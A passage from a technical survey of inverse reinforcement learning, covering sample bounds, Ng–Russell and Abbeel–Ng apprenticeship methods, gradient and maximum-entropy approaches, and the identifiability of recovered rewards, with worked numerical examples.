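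The limit comes from the proof and can be relaxed. The first row is the same for every action, so it cancels in Z_a1 − Z_a. Setting it to zero in every matrix leaves F unchanged, and then only the other rows have to satisfy condition (ii). In the cosine example, the remaining row sums to 0.71, which allows any γ below 0.7.

This repair doesn't cover the published experiment, which had Δ = 1.45 at γ = 0.7, where condition (ii) requires Δ < 0.71. The first row sums to only 1, so the value 1.45 must come from another row. The bound on the error in F also fails, since it holds only for Δ below 1/γ ≈ 1.43. The series for the expert's value still converges because the reward is bounded and γ is below 1. The experiment therefore shows the algorithm succeeding on a problem outside its guarantee. It supports the predicted growth in k but doesn't test the theorem as stated.

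The conditions for the trigonometric basis also have a gap. Dexter and colleagues use their bound on a sixth-order derivative of the density to derive a simplified sample bound that grows only as (1/β³) log(1/(βδ)). But three of the six derivatives are taken in s, which removes every term that depends on s′ alone. If the next state's density does not depend on the present state, the sixth-order derivative is zero however fast the density oscillates, and the basis may still need many functions. A separate bound on the derivatives in s′ would close this gap.

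### More dimensions

A grid with 40 points per axis has 1,600 points in two dimensions and about 4.1 billion in six. Dexter and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that the state variables split into blocks that evolve independently. With T blocks of at most q variables each, the problem requires on the order of T·exp(q) times the resources of a one-dimensional problem.

Their theorem assumes that every block has a reward under which the expert's action is strictly optimal, but such a reward may not exist. Suppose one block describes the driver's car and another describes a neighbouring car that ignores it. The driver's actions have no effect in the neighbour's block, so they tie under every reward there, and the fixed-margin program has no solution. The researcher can give such a block a reward of zero and solve only the others. More generally, ties in some blocks are harmless as long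 as, for each state and alternative action, the expert's action is strictly better in at least one block.

### A test that allows small errors

Kamoutsi and colleagues start from a different test of optimality, which also covers continuous actions and experts with randomised policies. They use costs instead of rewards, so the expert is optimal if no policy has a lower expected discounted cost.

The slack of a state and action is the quantity c − T*u from their normalisation, for a candidate cost c and any function u of the state:

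c(s,a) + γE[u(s′) | s, a] − u(s).

Integrating the slack against a policy's occupancy measure gives that policy's cost minus the average of u over the starting states. If the slack is never negative, this average is a lower bound on the cost of every policy. If the slack also integrates to zero against the expert's occupancy measure, the expert's cost equals the lower bound, so the expert is optimal.

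Conversely, linear programming duality guarantees that such a u exists whenever the expert is optimal. The requirement that the slack be zero wherever the expert goes is called complementary slackness.

With limited data, neither condition will hold exactly. A cost is ε-feasible if, for some u, the slack is at least −ε everywhere and integrates to at most ε against the expert's occupancy measure. The expert's cost is then at most ε above the average of u. The total mass of any occupancy measure is 1/(1 − γ), so no policy's cost is more than ε/(1 − γ) below that average. Adding the two gaps, the expert is within

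ε + ε/(1 − γ) = ((2 − γ)/(1 − γ)) ε

of optimal. This is 11ε for γ = 0.9 and 101ε for γ = 0.99. Kamoutsi and colleagues also prove the reverse: if the expert is this close to optimal, the cost is ε-feasible. The factor therefore can't be improved.

Their program uses separate bases for c and u and finds the smallest such ε. In each basis, the absolute values of the coefficients can sum to at most θ. If the bases represent the true c and u well, the smallest ε is close to zero. A large value suggests that the researcher needs more basis functions.

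### Random constraints

The slack condition still covers infinitely many states and actions. Kamoutsi and colleagues handle it with the scenario approach, a method from convex optimisation. They draw N state-action pairs at random and impose the condition only on those.

Let n be the number of unknowns in the program and p the share of all pairs, weighted by sampling probability, at which the solution may violate the condition. The solution stays within this share with probability at least 1 − δ if N is large enough that

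Σ_{i=0}^{n} C(N,i) p^i (1 − p)^{N−i} ≤ δ,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The sum is the probability that at most n of N independent draws land in a region of probability p. Each additional unknown gives the program another way to adapt to the sample, so a larger n requires a larger N.

With two unknowns, as in the interval example, p = 1/6 and δ = 0.01 require 48 states, compared with 26 for ruling out a single weight vector fixed in advance. The experiments of Kamoutsi and colleagues have nine cost coefficients, three value coefficients and ε, so n = 13. With p = δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 2,400 pairs, while a simpler upper bound that they use for their plots gives about 14,700.

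The dimension of the state space doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 2,400 pairs would be enough for a thousand-dimensional problem with 13 unknowns. But the guarantee limits only how often violations occur, not how large they are.

Kamoutsi and colleagues use smoothness to limit the size of the violations. If the slack changes by at most L per unit of distance, a violation of more than Lr at one point means the condition is violated throughout the surrounding ball of radius r. If every such ball has a probability greater than p, no violation can exceed Lr. So p has to be smaller than the probability of the least likely ball, which shrinks exponentially with dimension.

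Suppose state-action pairs are sampled uniformly from a unit cube, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. If L = 10 and the allowed additional violation is 0.1, then r = 0.01. A ball at a corner of the cube has probability 0.01^d, where d is the total number of state and action coordinates. With n = 13 and δ = 0.01, about 240,000 pairs are needed for d = 2 and 2.4 billion for d = 4. An even grid with the same radius needs 50^d points, which is 2,500 for d = 2 and 6.25 million for d = 4. Random sampling therefore needs more points than a grid to guarantee a bound on the worst violation. It saves work only if the researcher can accept rare violations of unknown size.

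Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that sampling from the expert's occupancy measure might scale better. The sample would also need some states that the expert avoids, because testing only the expert's states can miss a better policy, as in the earlier example with weights (−1.5, 1).

### Finite demonstrations and a numerical test

If the expert's policy and the transitions are unknown, Kamoutsi and colleagues replace each expectation with an average. They use m recorded trajectories to estimate the expert's cost, and a simulator to draw several next states from each sampled pair. For n_c cost basis functions bounded by 1, their theorem requires

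m ≥ 8θ²n_c ln(8n_c/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²).

If the space of states and actions has volume 1, θ must exceed 1/(1 − γ) for the proof to work, so the bound really grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴. With γ = 0.9, nine basis functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 520 million trajectories. Even then, the theorem only guarantees that the expert is within 1.1 of optimal, apart from the error due to the bases.

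The stated trajectory length is too short. For these values it is 30 steps, but the discounted sum of a basis function after step 30 can still reach 0.42, more than four times the permitted error. The omitted part shrinks exponentially with trajectory length, so about 20 more steps bring it below 0.05.

Their numerical test has a one-dimensional state and action, both between −10 and 10. The next state is −1.5 times the current state, plus the action, plus noise. The true cost is the square of the state plus the square of the action, and γ = 0.99. Both squares are among the nine cost basis functions, and the value basis contains the polynomials up to degree two, so the test measures sampling error more than the effect of the choice of basis.

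Across 1,000 runs, the recovered cost met the required tolerance more often as N increased. Under the recovered cost function, the expert's cost also came closer to the lowest achievable cost. The program needed far fewer samples than the theorem requires. When it estimated the transitions from simulated next states, it needed many more pairs to reach the same success rate.

### Very large state spaces

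Both continuous methods become impractical in high dimensions. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies whether linear structure in the transitions, as well as in the reward, helps. It considers linear MDPs, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in d known features of the state and action. The cosine example is a linear MDP, but the interval example isn't one for any finite d, because each state leads to a different point.

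They first show that the number of expert samples must grow at least in proportion to the number of states if the researcher wants the whole set of rewards that make the expert optimal and doesn't know the expert's policy. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the researcher can ask for its action in any state. In a continuous state space, no finite number of samples is enough. If the expert's policy is known, as Dexter and colleagues assume, the required number of exploration episodes depends on d and episode length but not on the number of states.

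Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose an easier task than describing the whole set when the expert's policy is unknown. The researcher takes one candidate reward and estimates how far the expert falls short of optimal under it. In their example, an expert chooses a muffin with a true reward of 1 over a cake worth 0.99 and a soup worth −1. A candidate that swaps the values of the muffin and cake gives a shortfall of 0.01. A candidate that assigns −1 to the muffin and cake and 1 to the soup gives a shortfall of 2. An exact test would reject both candidates, although the first is nearly right.

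For each reward, the CATY-IRL algorithm estimates the expert's value from demonstrations and the optimal value from its own exploration. It accepts the reward if the expert's estimated shortfall, the optimal value minus the expert's value, is no more than a threshold. If every estimated shortfall is within ε of the true one, a threshold of ε accepts every reward that makes the expert optimal and rejects every reward with a true shortfall above 2ε.

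For episodes of H steps, the number of demonstrations grows like H³d/ε² and the number of exploration episodes like H⁵d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Neither bound depends on the number of states, but doubling the episode length multiplies the exploration bound by 32. Lazzati and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the assumptions of a linear MDP are too strong for many real problems.

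These results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Learning the whole set requires knowing what the expert does in every state, whereas testing one reward requires only two average values. Those averages depend on the starting distribution, so a reward can pass the test even if the expert acts badly in rarely reached states. The grid method of Dexter and colleagues rules this out, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with dimension.

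More demonstrations can also narrow the set of possible rewards when the demonstrators are not optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several imperfect demonstrators in a finite MDP, each with a known upper limit on how suboptimal it is. Each limit gives a linear constraint on the reward, and the researcher keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them.

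A new demonstrator is certain to shrink this set if it visits enough new state-action pairs and its limit is low enough. Rewards here are scaled to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all pairs. If earlier demonstrators have visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its discounted time on other pairs, a limit below 0.2/100 = 0.002 is enough.

Kim and colleagues also bound how far a truly optimal policy can fall short under any remaining reward. The shortfall is at most the distance between the policy's occupancy measure and a mixture of the demonstrators' measures, plus the average of the demonstrators' limits, weighted by the same mixture. A second theorem doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires the demonstrators' constraints to rule out every reward under which the optimal policy would do badly. Both theorems assume the occupancy measures are known, so neither accounts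 for the trajectories needed to estimate them.

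## Recovering weights when only trajectories are seen

Recordings of an expert show only the states along a few paths. To test a single departure from the expert's policy, a researcher needs the value of taking a different action and then following that policy. If the action leads to a state the expert never reached, the recordings don't show what the expert would do next.

Averaging over the recorded runs does give an estimate of the expert's feature expectations μ_E, and a simulator gives those of any other complete policy. The researcher can therefore compare the expert with a whole rival policy π, which should not earn more from the same starting states:

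w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ 0.

Each competing policy gives one linear inequality on the reward weights. There are infinitely many such policies, and most rule out very few rewards, so the early methods build a list of useful ones iteratively.

### Ng and Russell's loop

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents its third algorithm as the one for this more realistic case. The Gradient describes it as a loop, and Arthur Fischer's seminar paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the objective:

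1. Start the list of rivals with an arbitrary policy, and estimate its feature expectations from simulated runs.
2. Find the weights that maximise Σ_j p(w·(μ_E − μ(π_j))) over the rivals π_j on the list, with |w_i| ≤ 1 for every i. The function p again doubles negative values.
3. Compute the best policy for the resulting reward.
4. Add that policy to the list and return to step 2, until the reward is satisfactory.

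Step 3 makes the list useful because each new rival is the policy that does best under the current weights. If those weights are wrong, that policy is the most likely to reveal the error.

In the interval example, suppose that every recorded run starts at s = 0. Nothing is random, so a single long run gives μ_E = (2/3, 10/21). Suppose also that the only rival policy is "always left", which stays at 0 and has feature expectations of zero. The weights (1, −1) pass this comparison because they give the expert a value of 4/21, about 0.19, and the rival a value of 0.

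The best policy for the reward s − s² alternates between right and left. It visits 0, 1/2, 1/4, 5/8 and so on, staying near the middle, and earns 8/35, about 0.23. Its feature expectations are (4/9, 68/315), which adds the inequality

70w_1 + 82w_2 ≥ 0.

The weights (1, −1) fail this, so the next round rejects them.

Rival policies that differ from the expert only late in a run are harder to use. Under the weights (1, −0.7), going right is a mistake at every state above 5/6. The expert first reaches such a state, 7/8, after three steps. A rival that goes left once at that point and then right forever beats the expert by only 0.001, and no rival beats the expert by as much as 0.01. A small estimation error would hide an advantage this small. The constraint at s = 7/8 is violated by 0.017, but discounting shrinks the violation when whole policies are compared.

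With "always left" as the only comparison policy, Ng and Russell's own step 2 returns (1, 1) here rather than (1, −1), which matches the linear program over single states. The expert's policy is optimal for that reward, so comparison policies added later cannot change the result.

Ng and Russell tested the loop on a continuous version of a 5 × 5 grid (described in Shaz-5). The states fill the unit square, and each action moves the agent 0.2 in a compass direction, plus noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner square where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere, so 4% of the area carries reward. Reaching the corner does not end the run. The candidate rewards are weighted sums of two-dimensional Gaussian bumps.

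Shaz-5's replication reports "reasonable solutions" but gives no error figures. Smooth bumps can't reproduce the jump in the true reward, but they can still produce a good policy, since any reward that rises towards that corner sends the agent there. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether the loop finds useful rewards, but a weak test of whether it finds the true one. Parr's slides call the algorithm an important first step, but not very practical or efficient.

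### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng gave the loop a stopping rule and a guarantee. Their max-margin method replaces step 2 with

t = max over ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1 of min over j of w·(μ_E − μ(π_j)).

The new method looks for the weights that maximize the expert's margin over the best rival on the list. Ng and Russell instead add up the margins, so a few terrible rivals can dominate the total. The new problem is the same one solved by a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, with the expert as one group and the rivals as the other.

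The loop stops once t ≤ ε. At that point, for every weight vector of length at most 1, some policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. But which policy does so may depend on the weights, and the true weights are unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest either having a person choose a good policy from the list or mixing the policies. To mix them, the researcher finds the weighted average of their feature expectations that is closest to μ_E, then picks a policy at random at the start of each run with the corresponding probabilities. This mixture is within ε of the expert for every such weight vector and needs at most k + 1 policies.

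A mixture of policies can match the expert's feature expectations without behaving like the expert. Suppose a road has two lanes, the features are one indicator for each lane, and the expert starts in either lane with equal probability and changes lanes at every step. A mixture that chooses a lane by coin flip at the start, moves to it and stays there has exactly the same feature expectations.

The projection method avoids the quadratic program. It keeps a single point μ̄, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. In each round:

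1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄, the direction from the current point to the expert.
2. Compute the best policy for w and its feature expectations μ.
3. Move μ̄ to the point on the line through μ̄ and μ that is closest to μ_E.
4. Stop when the distance from μ̄ to μ_E is at most ε.

On the interval, starting from the policy "always left" gives first weights of (0.67, 0.48). The reward with these weights rises all the way to 1, so the best policy is to go right forever, and the method stops after solving one control problem. If the true reward is s − 0.6s², this policy is perfect, but the second weight has the wrong sign.

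Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Its guarantees depend only on matching feature expectations and don't require the expert to be optimal.

### How many rounds and how many recordings

Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) )

rounds, for basis functions between 0 and 1. The proof shows that each round multiplies the distance to the expert by at most √k/√(k + (1−γ)²ε²), as long as the distance is still above ε. (Their lemma prints a weaker factor, with k² in place of k under the root, but the proof of the theorem uses this one, which follows from the correct bound on the length of a feature vector.)

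With k = 64, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the explicit form of the bound gives about 260,000 rounds, and each round requires solving a control problem. In the experiments, 30 rounds were enough.

The second theorem covers the recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy comes within ε of the expert's value under any true reward whose absolute weights sum to at most 1, if the number of recorded trajectories is

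m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The derivation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of m independent values is far from its mean. Abbeel and Ng apply it to each of the k feature expectations and require each estimate to be within ε/(2√k) of its true value. The estimated vector is then within ε/2 of the true one, which leaves an allowed error of ε/2 for stopping the loop early.

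For the same values and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 402,000 trajectories. It is this large mostly because the error is measured by the length of the whole vector. If the aim were only to estimate the expert's value to within 0.25 under every such reward, each feature expectation would need an accuracy of 0.25 instead of 0.031, and about 6,300 trajectories would be enough.

The experiments needed far fewer trajectories than the theorem requires. In one, an agent moved on a 128 × 128 grid, with a 30% chance that a move went in a random direction. The grid was divided into 64 blocks, each with its own indicator feature, and about a tenth of the blocks carried a reward. Abbeel and Ng report that "only a few" expert trajectories brought the learned policy close to the expert's performance. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the theorem would require about 40 million trajectories with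 ε = 0.5, or 402,000 if ε grows tenfold along with the range of possible values.

Three methods that copied actions directly needed many more trajectories. One repeated the expert's action in states that appeared in the trajectories and acted at random elsewhere, so it needed trajectories covering most of the grid. The other two chose actions by block and never reached the expert's level, because the best action varies within a block. A reward on 64 blocks generalises better here because the expert's true reward had that form. Specifying in advance which blocks mattered further reduced the number of trajectories needed.

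The driving experiment had no true reward. One of the researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, at a fixed speed faster than the other traffic. The basis had five functions for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on a discretised version of the problem, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

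| Style | Collisions, human | Collisions, learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty (hit as many cars as possible) | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The learned policies imitate the styles well, though not perfectly. The human driving in the nasty style spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, against 32% for the learned policy. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, and the signs in the table support this, but the magnitudes are less trustworthy. In the last style, the driver wanted only to stay in the middle lane, yet the weights are −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. Nothing in the instructions explains that difference, and the demonstration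 contains no information about which lane is worse because the driver never visited either.

### Conditions on the gradient

Both loops solve a new control problem in every round, which is expensive on a continuum. Calculus offers a way to avoid this. Suppose that the expert's policy depends smoothly on parameters θ, and write J_i(θ) for its i-th feature expectation. If the expert has chosen θ to maximise Σ_i w_iJ_i(θ), and θ is not at the edge of its allowed range, the gradient must vanish:

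w_1∇J_1 + … + w_k∇J_k = 0.

If the k gradients are the columns of a matrix, multiplying that matrix by the true weights gives zero, so the weights lie in its null space. Pirotta and Restelli (2016) built an inverse method that looks for weights that make this product, the policy gradient, as small as possible.

The researcher can estimate the matrix from the recordings alone. They first fit θ to the expert's actions. Then, for each run, they multiply the discounted sum of φ_i by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken, and average the results over runs. The expert's policy must be at least slightly random, but the method doesn't require a simulator or a model of the transitions.

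For an illustration, let the expert on the interval start at 0 and go right with the same probability θ in every state. The feature expectations are

J_1 = 2θ/3 and J_2 = 2θ/7 + 4θ²/21.

An expert with θ = 1/2 has derivatives of 2/3 and 10/21, so the condition is 14w_1 + 10w_2 = 0. The weights must therefore be a multiple of (5, −7), which is more specific than the cone of weights for the expert who always goes right. If the researcher estimates θ from 100 recorded decisions, the standard error is 0.05, and an error of that size in either direction moves the ratio w_2/w_1 from −1.4 to −1.46 or −1.35.

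But the null space also contains (−5, 7). Under (5, −7), the expert's value is (4/3)(θ − θ²), which is greatest at θ = 1/2. Under (−5, 7), the value is negated, so θ = 1/2 is the worst choice. The gradient at θ = 1/2 is zero in both cases. A zero gradient is necessary for an interior optimum, but the gradient is also zero at minima, saddle points, and local maxima far below the global one. Checking the second derivative rules out minima and saddle points.

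Even with the correct sign, the expert is only optimal within the chosen family of policies. Under (5, −7), going right with probability 1/2 earns 1/3, while the alternating policy, which isn't in the family, earns 0.71. The zero-gradient condition also holds for every reward that makes all policies equally good, and it can fail when an optimal expert is at the edge of the family. For example, the original expert has θ = 1, where both derivatives are positive. It is optimal under (1, 1), but the gradient isn't zero, because the reward earned would keep rising if θ could exceed 1.

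With real data, usually only w = 0 makes the estimated gradient Σ_i w_i∇J_i exactly zero, so the researcher minimises its length under some normalisation of w. With k basis functions, finding a unique direction for w also requires k − 1 independent equations, so a policy with three parameters can't determine twenty weights.

Control theorists use the same idea in inverse optimal control. The dynamics are known and the expert minimises a weighted sum of costs, so the derivative of the total cost with respect to each control should be zero, and any difference from zero is called the residual. The dynamics enter as constraints, each with a multiplier that becomes another unknown. The residuals are linear in both the weights and the multipliers, so minimising the sum of their squares is an ordinary least-squares problem.

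Suppose a driver who is d metres from the centre of the lane steers back by u metres, choosing u to minimise w_1(d − u)² + w_2u². The first term penalises the remaining offset, and the second penalises steering. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives w_1(d − u) = w_2u. If the driver corrects 0.8 metres of a 1-metre offset and, another time, 0.35 metres of a 0.5-metre offset, the first observation implies w_1/w_2 = 4 and the second implies 2.33. Fixing w_2 = 1 and minimising the sum of the squared residuals of this equation gives a ratio of 3.4, while fixing w_1 = 1 gives 3.6. The two answers differ only because a residual has no natural unit, which a model of the expert's errors would supply.

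### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a model. They treat the expert as noisy and make paths with higher reward exponentially more likely. When the transitions are deterministic,

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w),

where f(path) is the vector of basis functions summed along the path. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Among all the distributions over paths that reproduce the expert's average features, this one has the largest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference between paths beyond what those averages require.

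The researcher chooses the weights that make the recorded paths most likely. If f̄ is the average of f over the recordings, the average log-likelihood is

w·f̄ − log Z(w).

The first term is linear in w. The second derivatives of log Z form the covariance matrix of f under the model, and a variance is never negative, so log Z is convex. The log-likelihood is therefore concave, and any local maximum is also a global maximum. Its gradient is f̄ minus the model's expected features, so at the best weights the model's expected features match the expert's, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Ziebart and colleagues claim that their method has the same performance guarantees as earlier methods.

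The argument requires the reward to be linear in its parameters and Z to be finite. If the reward is nonlinear, w·f̄ is no longer linear and false peaks can appear. Z is finite for runs of fixed length with finitely many paths, but it can be infinite for endless runs. Random transitions are a further problem because the outcome of a path then depends on chance as well as choice. Fischer notes that the usual formula for that case is an approximation that requires the randomness to have a limited effect on behaviour.

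On the interval, a run of two moves from s = 0 can follow four paths: right-right, right-left, left-right and left-left. Without discounting, the model gives right-right a probability of 57% under the weights (1, 1), and tripling both weights raises this to 93%. If every recorded run goes right twice, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so no finite weights maximize it. The researcher then has to limit the size of the weights, as in the linear programs. If the expert sometimes goes left, the runs determine the scale of the weights, which measures how reliably the expert picks the better path.

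Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for real navigation and driving. According to Fischer, their data covered 100,000 miles of driving on a road network with 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. On a finite network, a recursion similar to value iteration computes Z without listing the paths.

### The normalising integral on a continuum

When states and actions are continuous, Z becomes an integral over every possible sequence of actions. The recursion needs a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. A robot arm with eight joints has 16 state variables (an angle and a velocity for each joint), so ten cells per variable make 10^16 cells. The fit is still convex, but computing its objective even once on such a grid is infeasible.

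*Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates the integral Z from samples. It alternates between updating the cost function and improving a policy that the robot runs, so that new samples concentrate on paths with low cost under the current function. These paths contribute most to Z, and random sampling would almost never find them.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid sampling by approximating the integral near each demonstration. Let r(u) be the total reward for the sequence of actions u. Let g be its gradient at the demonstrated actions and H its matrix of second derivatives. Near the demonstration, they replace r with the quadratic function that has the same value, gradient and second derivatives. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian curve, whose integral has a formula, and the log-likelihood becomes

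½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d_u/2) log 2π,

where d_u is the number of action variables in the whole run.

At a peak of the reward, H is negative definite, so the first term is at most zero. It penalises a squared residual, as in inverse optimal control, but scales it by the curvature. The same gradient counts for less on a sharply curved peak because the top is closer. The second term favours sharply curved peaks and prevents the weights from shrinking to zero.

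In the steering example, the reward is already quadratic, so the approximation is exact. It gives w_1 = 390 and w_2 = 110, a ratio of 3.55, and neither weight had to be fixed in advance. The size of the weights is also meaningful, since it corresponds to steering errors of about 3 centimetres, the typical scatter in the two observations.

For a linear reward, g and H are both linear in w. The approximate log-likelihood is then concave wherever H is negative definite, because gᵀ(−H)⁻¹g is jointly convex in g and −H and the log-determinant is concave. The approximation therefore keeps the main advantage of the exact fit. Finding initial weights that make H negative definite can be difficult, since under a poor guess the reward may curve upward around the demonstration. Levine and Koltun add an artificial basis function with a curvature of −1 in every direction, double its weight until H is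 negative definite, and then gradually reduce that weight to zero.

Evaluating the formula directly takes time proportional to the cube of the path's length. Linearising the dynamics makes the time proportional to the length itself. (Anyone who implements this version needs the erratum that Levine and Koltun published, because the paper indexes one of the matrices wrongly.)

The approximation only assumes that small changes to the demonstration would make it worse. A driver who handles every turn well but takes a long route still counts as a good example. Levine and Koltun tested this on a two-dimensional plane where the reward had a central peak surrounded by four pits, with a penalty on large actions. The basis contained 25 Gaussian bumps and the squared size of the action. They scored each recovered reward by computing its best paths from 32 new starting points and measuring how much true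 reward those paths lost.

The linear-reward and kernel-reward versions of the paper's method both converged to the correct policy, whether the demonstrations were globally or only locally optimal. The linear version needed fewer examples. Maximum entropy on a grid failed to converge to the correct policy from locally optimal examples, however many it received. On the robot arm, the grid method became intractable beyond two joints, while the paper's method still worked with eight and lost little accuracy. When the basis contained only the position of the arm's tip, the linear version failed because it couldn't express a peak surrounded by pits, but the kernel version succeeded.

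Levine and Koltun also recorded people driving in a simulator with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. From sixteen 13-second examples per style, the kernel version reproduced an aggressive driver's average speed almost exactly (158.1 km/h against 158.2). It was less accurate for a tailgater, whose learned policy drove at 97.5 km/h against the human's 115.3 and never passed in front of another car. They describe the learned statistics as closely resembling the human ones, which overstates the match for the tailgater.

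A purely local method also has limitations. If a demonstration is the best path overall, it provides information about distant alternatives that the method does not use. The method needs differentiable basis functions, so indicators for lanes or regions are unsuitable. The published version also requires deterministic dynamics and runs of fixed length.

### Recent uses

Maximum entropy is still used, for example in the 2026 papers by Alkır and colleagues and by Rusu and colleagues. For problems with random transitions, researchers now often use maximum *causal* entropy, which models an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for the randomness of each choice given only what the expert has seen so far.

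A convex fit can still fail. The software library econirl (documentation dated 2026) includes a test of the causal method on a small taxi grid with three reward weights. Two of the weights, on a per-step penalty and a distance feature, were unidentified, meaning that changing them doesn't change the predicted choices. The algorithm can let such weights drift, and the learned policy collapsed in one of three replications.

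Concavity ensures that every local maximum of the likelihood is global, but many different weight vectors can still reach that maximum. In runs of fixed length, for instance, a constant reward per step cancels between exp(w·f) and Z, so no number of recordings can reveal it. A small penalty on the size of the weights stops the drift by selecting one of these vectors, but the selection then reflects the penalty rather than the expert's behaviour. f-IRL, which predicted behaviour best in the same test, doesn't use the three features. It learns a separate reward for every state-action pair, which is possible on a small grid but not in a continuous state space.

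## Checking what the recovered weights mean

A recovered weight vector can support three claims: that the expert is optimal under the recovered reward, that this reward reproduces the expert's behaviour, and that the weights match the expert's true weights. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

To check the first claim, the researcher can test whether the optimality constraints hold in every state. If they do, the expert is optimal under the recovered reward, but the zero reward also passes this test. To check the second claim, the researcher has to solve the control problem under the recovered reward and see whether the expert's policy is the only optimal one. The zero reward fails this test because it makes every policy optimal. In the interval example, the weights (11, −7) also fail because they leave the expert indifferent between right and left at s = 1.

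Neither test supports the third claim. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, generated a random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a separate reward for each state-action pair. Using the true transitions and the expert's exact action probabilities, they fitted a reward from six random starting points. The fits reproduced the expert's policy almost perfectly, but the fitted rewards were wrong. More data could not have helped, because there was no sampling error.

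### How much the behaviour leaves open

In the interval example, the feasible weights form a cone of about 158 degrees, from the direction (11, −7) to (−5, 7). The ambiguity is easier to interpret if we fix the scale of the reward. Every non-zero weight vector in the cone gives s = 1 a higher reward than s = 0, so we can rescale until R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1, which means w_1 + w_2 = 1. The constraints then allow any w_1 from −2.5 to 2.75, and the reward at s = 1/2 can range from −0.375 to 0.94.

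This makes no difference as long as the agent only has to move right. But suppose it must now choose between staying at 0 forever and staying at 1/2 forever. If the true weights are (−1, 1.5), the reward is 0 at the first point and −0.125 at the second, so the expert would stay at 0. Ng and Russell's program returns (1, 1), which also makes "always right" optimal in the original problem but gives a reward of 0.75 at s = 1/2. An agent that plans with these weights would stay at 1/2 and lose 0.25 in total.

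Rewards that rank 0 above 1/2 occupy only about 9 of the cone's 158 degrees, so the recovered weights rank the two correctly for most rewards in the cone. But the data give no reason to assume that all directions are equally likely.

The difference in value between two fixed plans is linear in the weights, so a plan that is better on both edges of the cone is better throughout it. Under (11, −7), the reward is 4 at s = 1 and 3.75 at s = 1/2. Under (−5, 7), it is 2 at s = 1 and −0.75 at s = 1/2. Staying at 1 is therefore better than staying at 1/2 under every feasible reward, even though the signs of both weights are unknown.

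### Changes that behaviour cannot reveal

Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes what an optimal expert does. Adding a constant doesn't either, unless the agent can end the process early, as in the mountain car. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which it may do because it likes B or because it dislikes A. If A and B are the only places, the rewards (0, 1) and (−1, 0) for A and B differ only by a constant.

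Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a constant shift and a positive rescaling. They normalize every non-constant reward to have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, and count two rewards as the same if their normalized versions are identical.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. It adds

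c(s) − γE[c(s′) | s, a]

to the reward, where c is any bounded function of the state, called the potential. The agent receives c(s) now, and the deduction cancels, on average, what it will receive for the next state. Over a whole run, only c at the starting state is left. Every policy gains this same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

A reward that depends only on the state can include this term only if the potential has the same expected value after every action. On the interval, the two destinations are always 1/2 apart, so any potential that repeats every 1/2 qualifies. For c(s) = cos 4πs, its value at either destination is cos 2πs, and the added reward is

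cos 4πs − ½ cos 2πs.

Under this reward alone, every policy starting from s has value cos 4πs. If the basis contained both cosines, a researcher could add any multiple of this combination to the recovered reward without affecting any of the constraints.

We can find such combinations by stacking the vectors of advantage coefficients (d_1, …, d_k) for many states and alternative actions as the rows of a matrix D. Then Dw lists the expert's advantages under the weights w, and the invisible combinations are the null space of D, the weights for which Dw = 0.

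If the advantage is zero for every state and action, then V = R + γP_aV for every action a. Rearranging gives R = V − γP_aV, a shaping term with V as its potential. For state-only rewards, the null space therefore contains exactly the shaping terms that the basis can express, with constants as a special case.

Estimated advantages are rarely exactly zero, so the researcher computes the singular values of D, which measure how strongly each direction of the weights affects the advantages. If a singular value is no larger than the estimation error, the data can't resolve the corresponding direction. For s and s² on the interval, no singular value is zero, but the weakest direction, roughly (0.76, −0.65), affects the advantages only about a tenth as much as the strongest.

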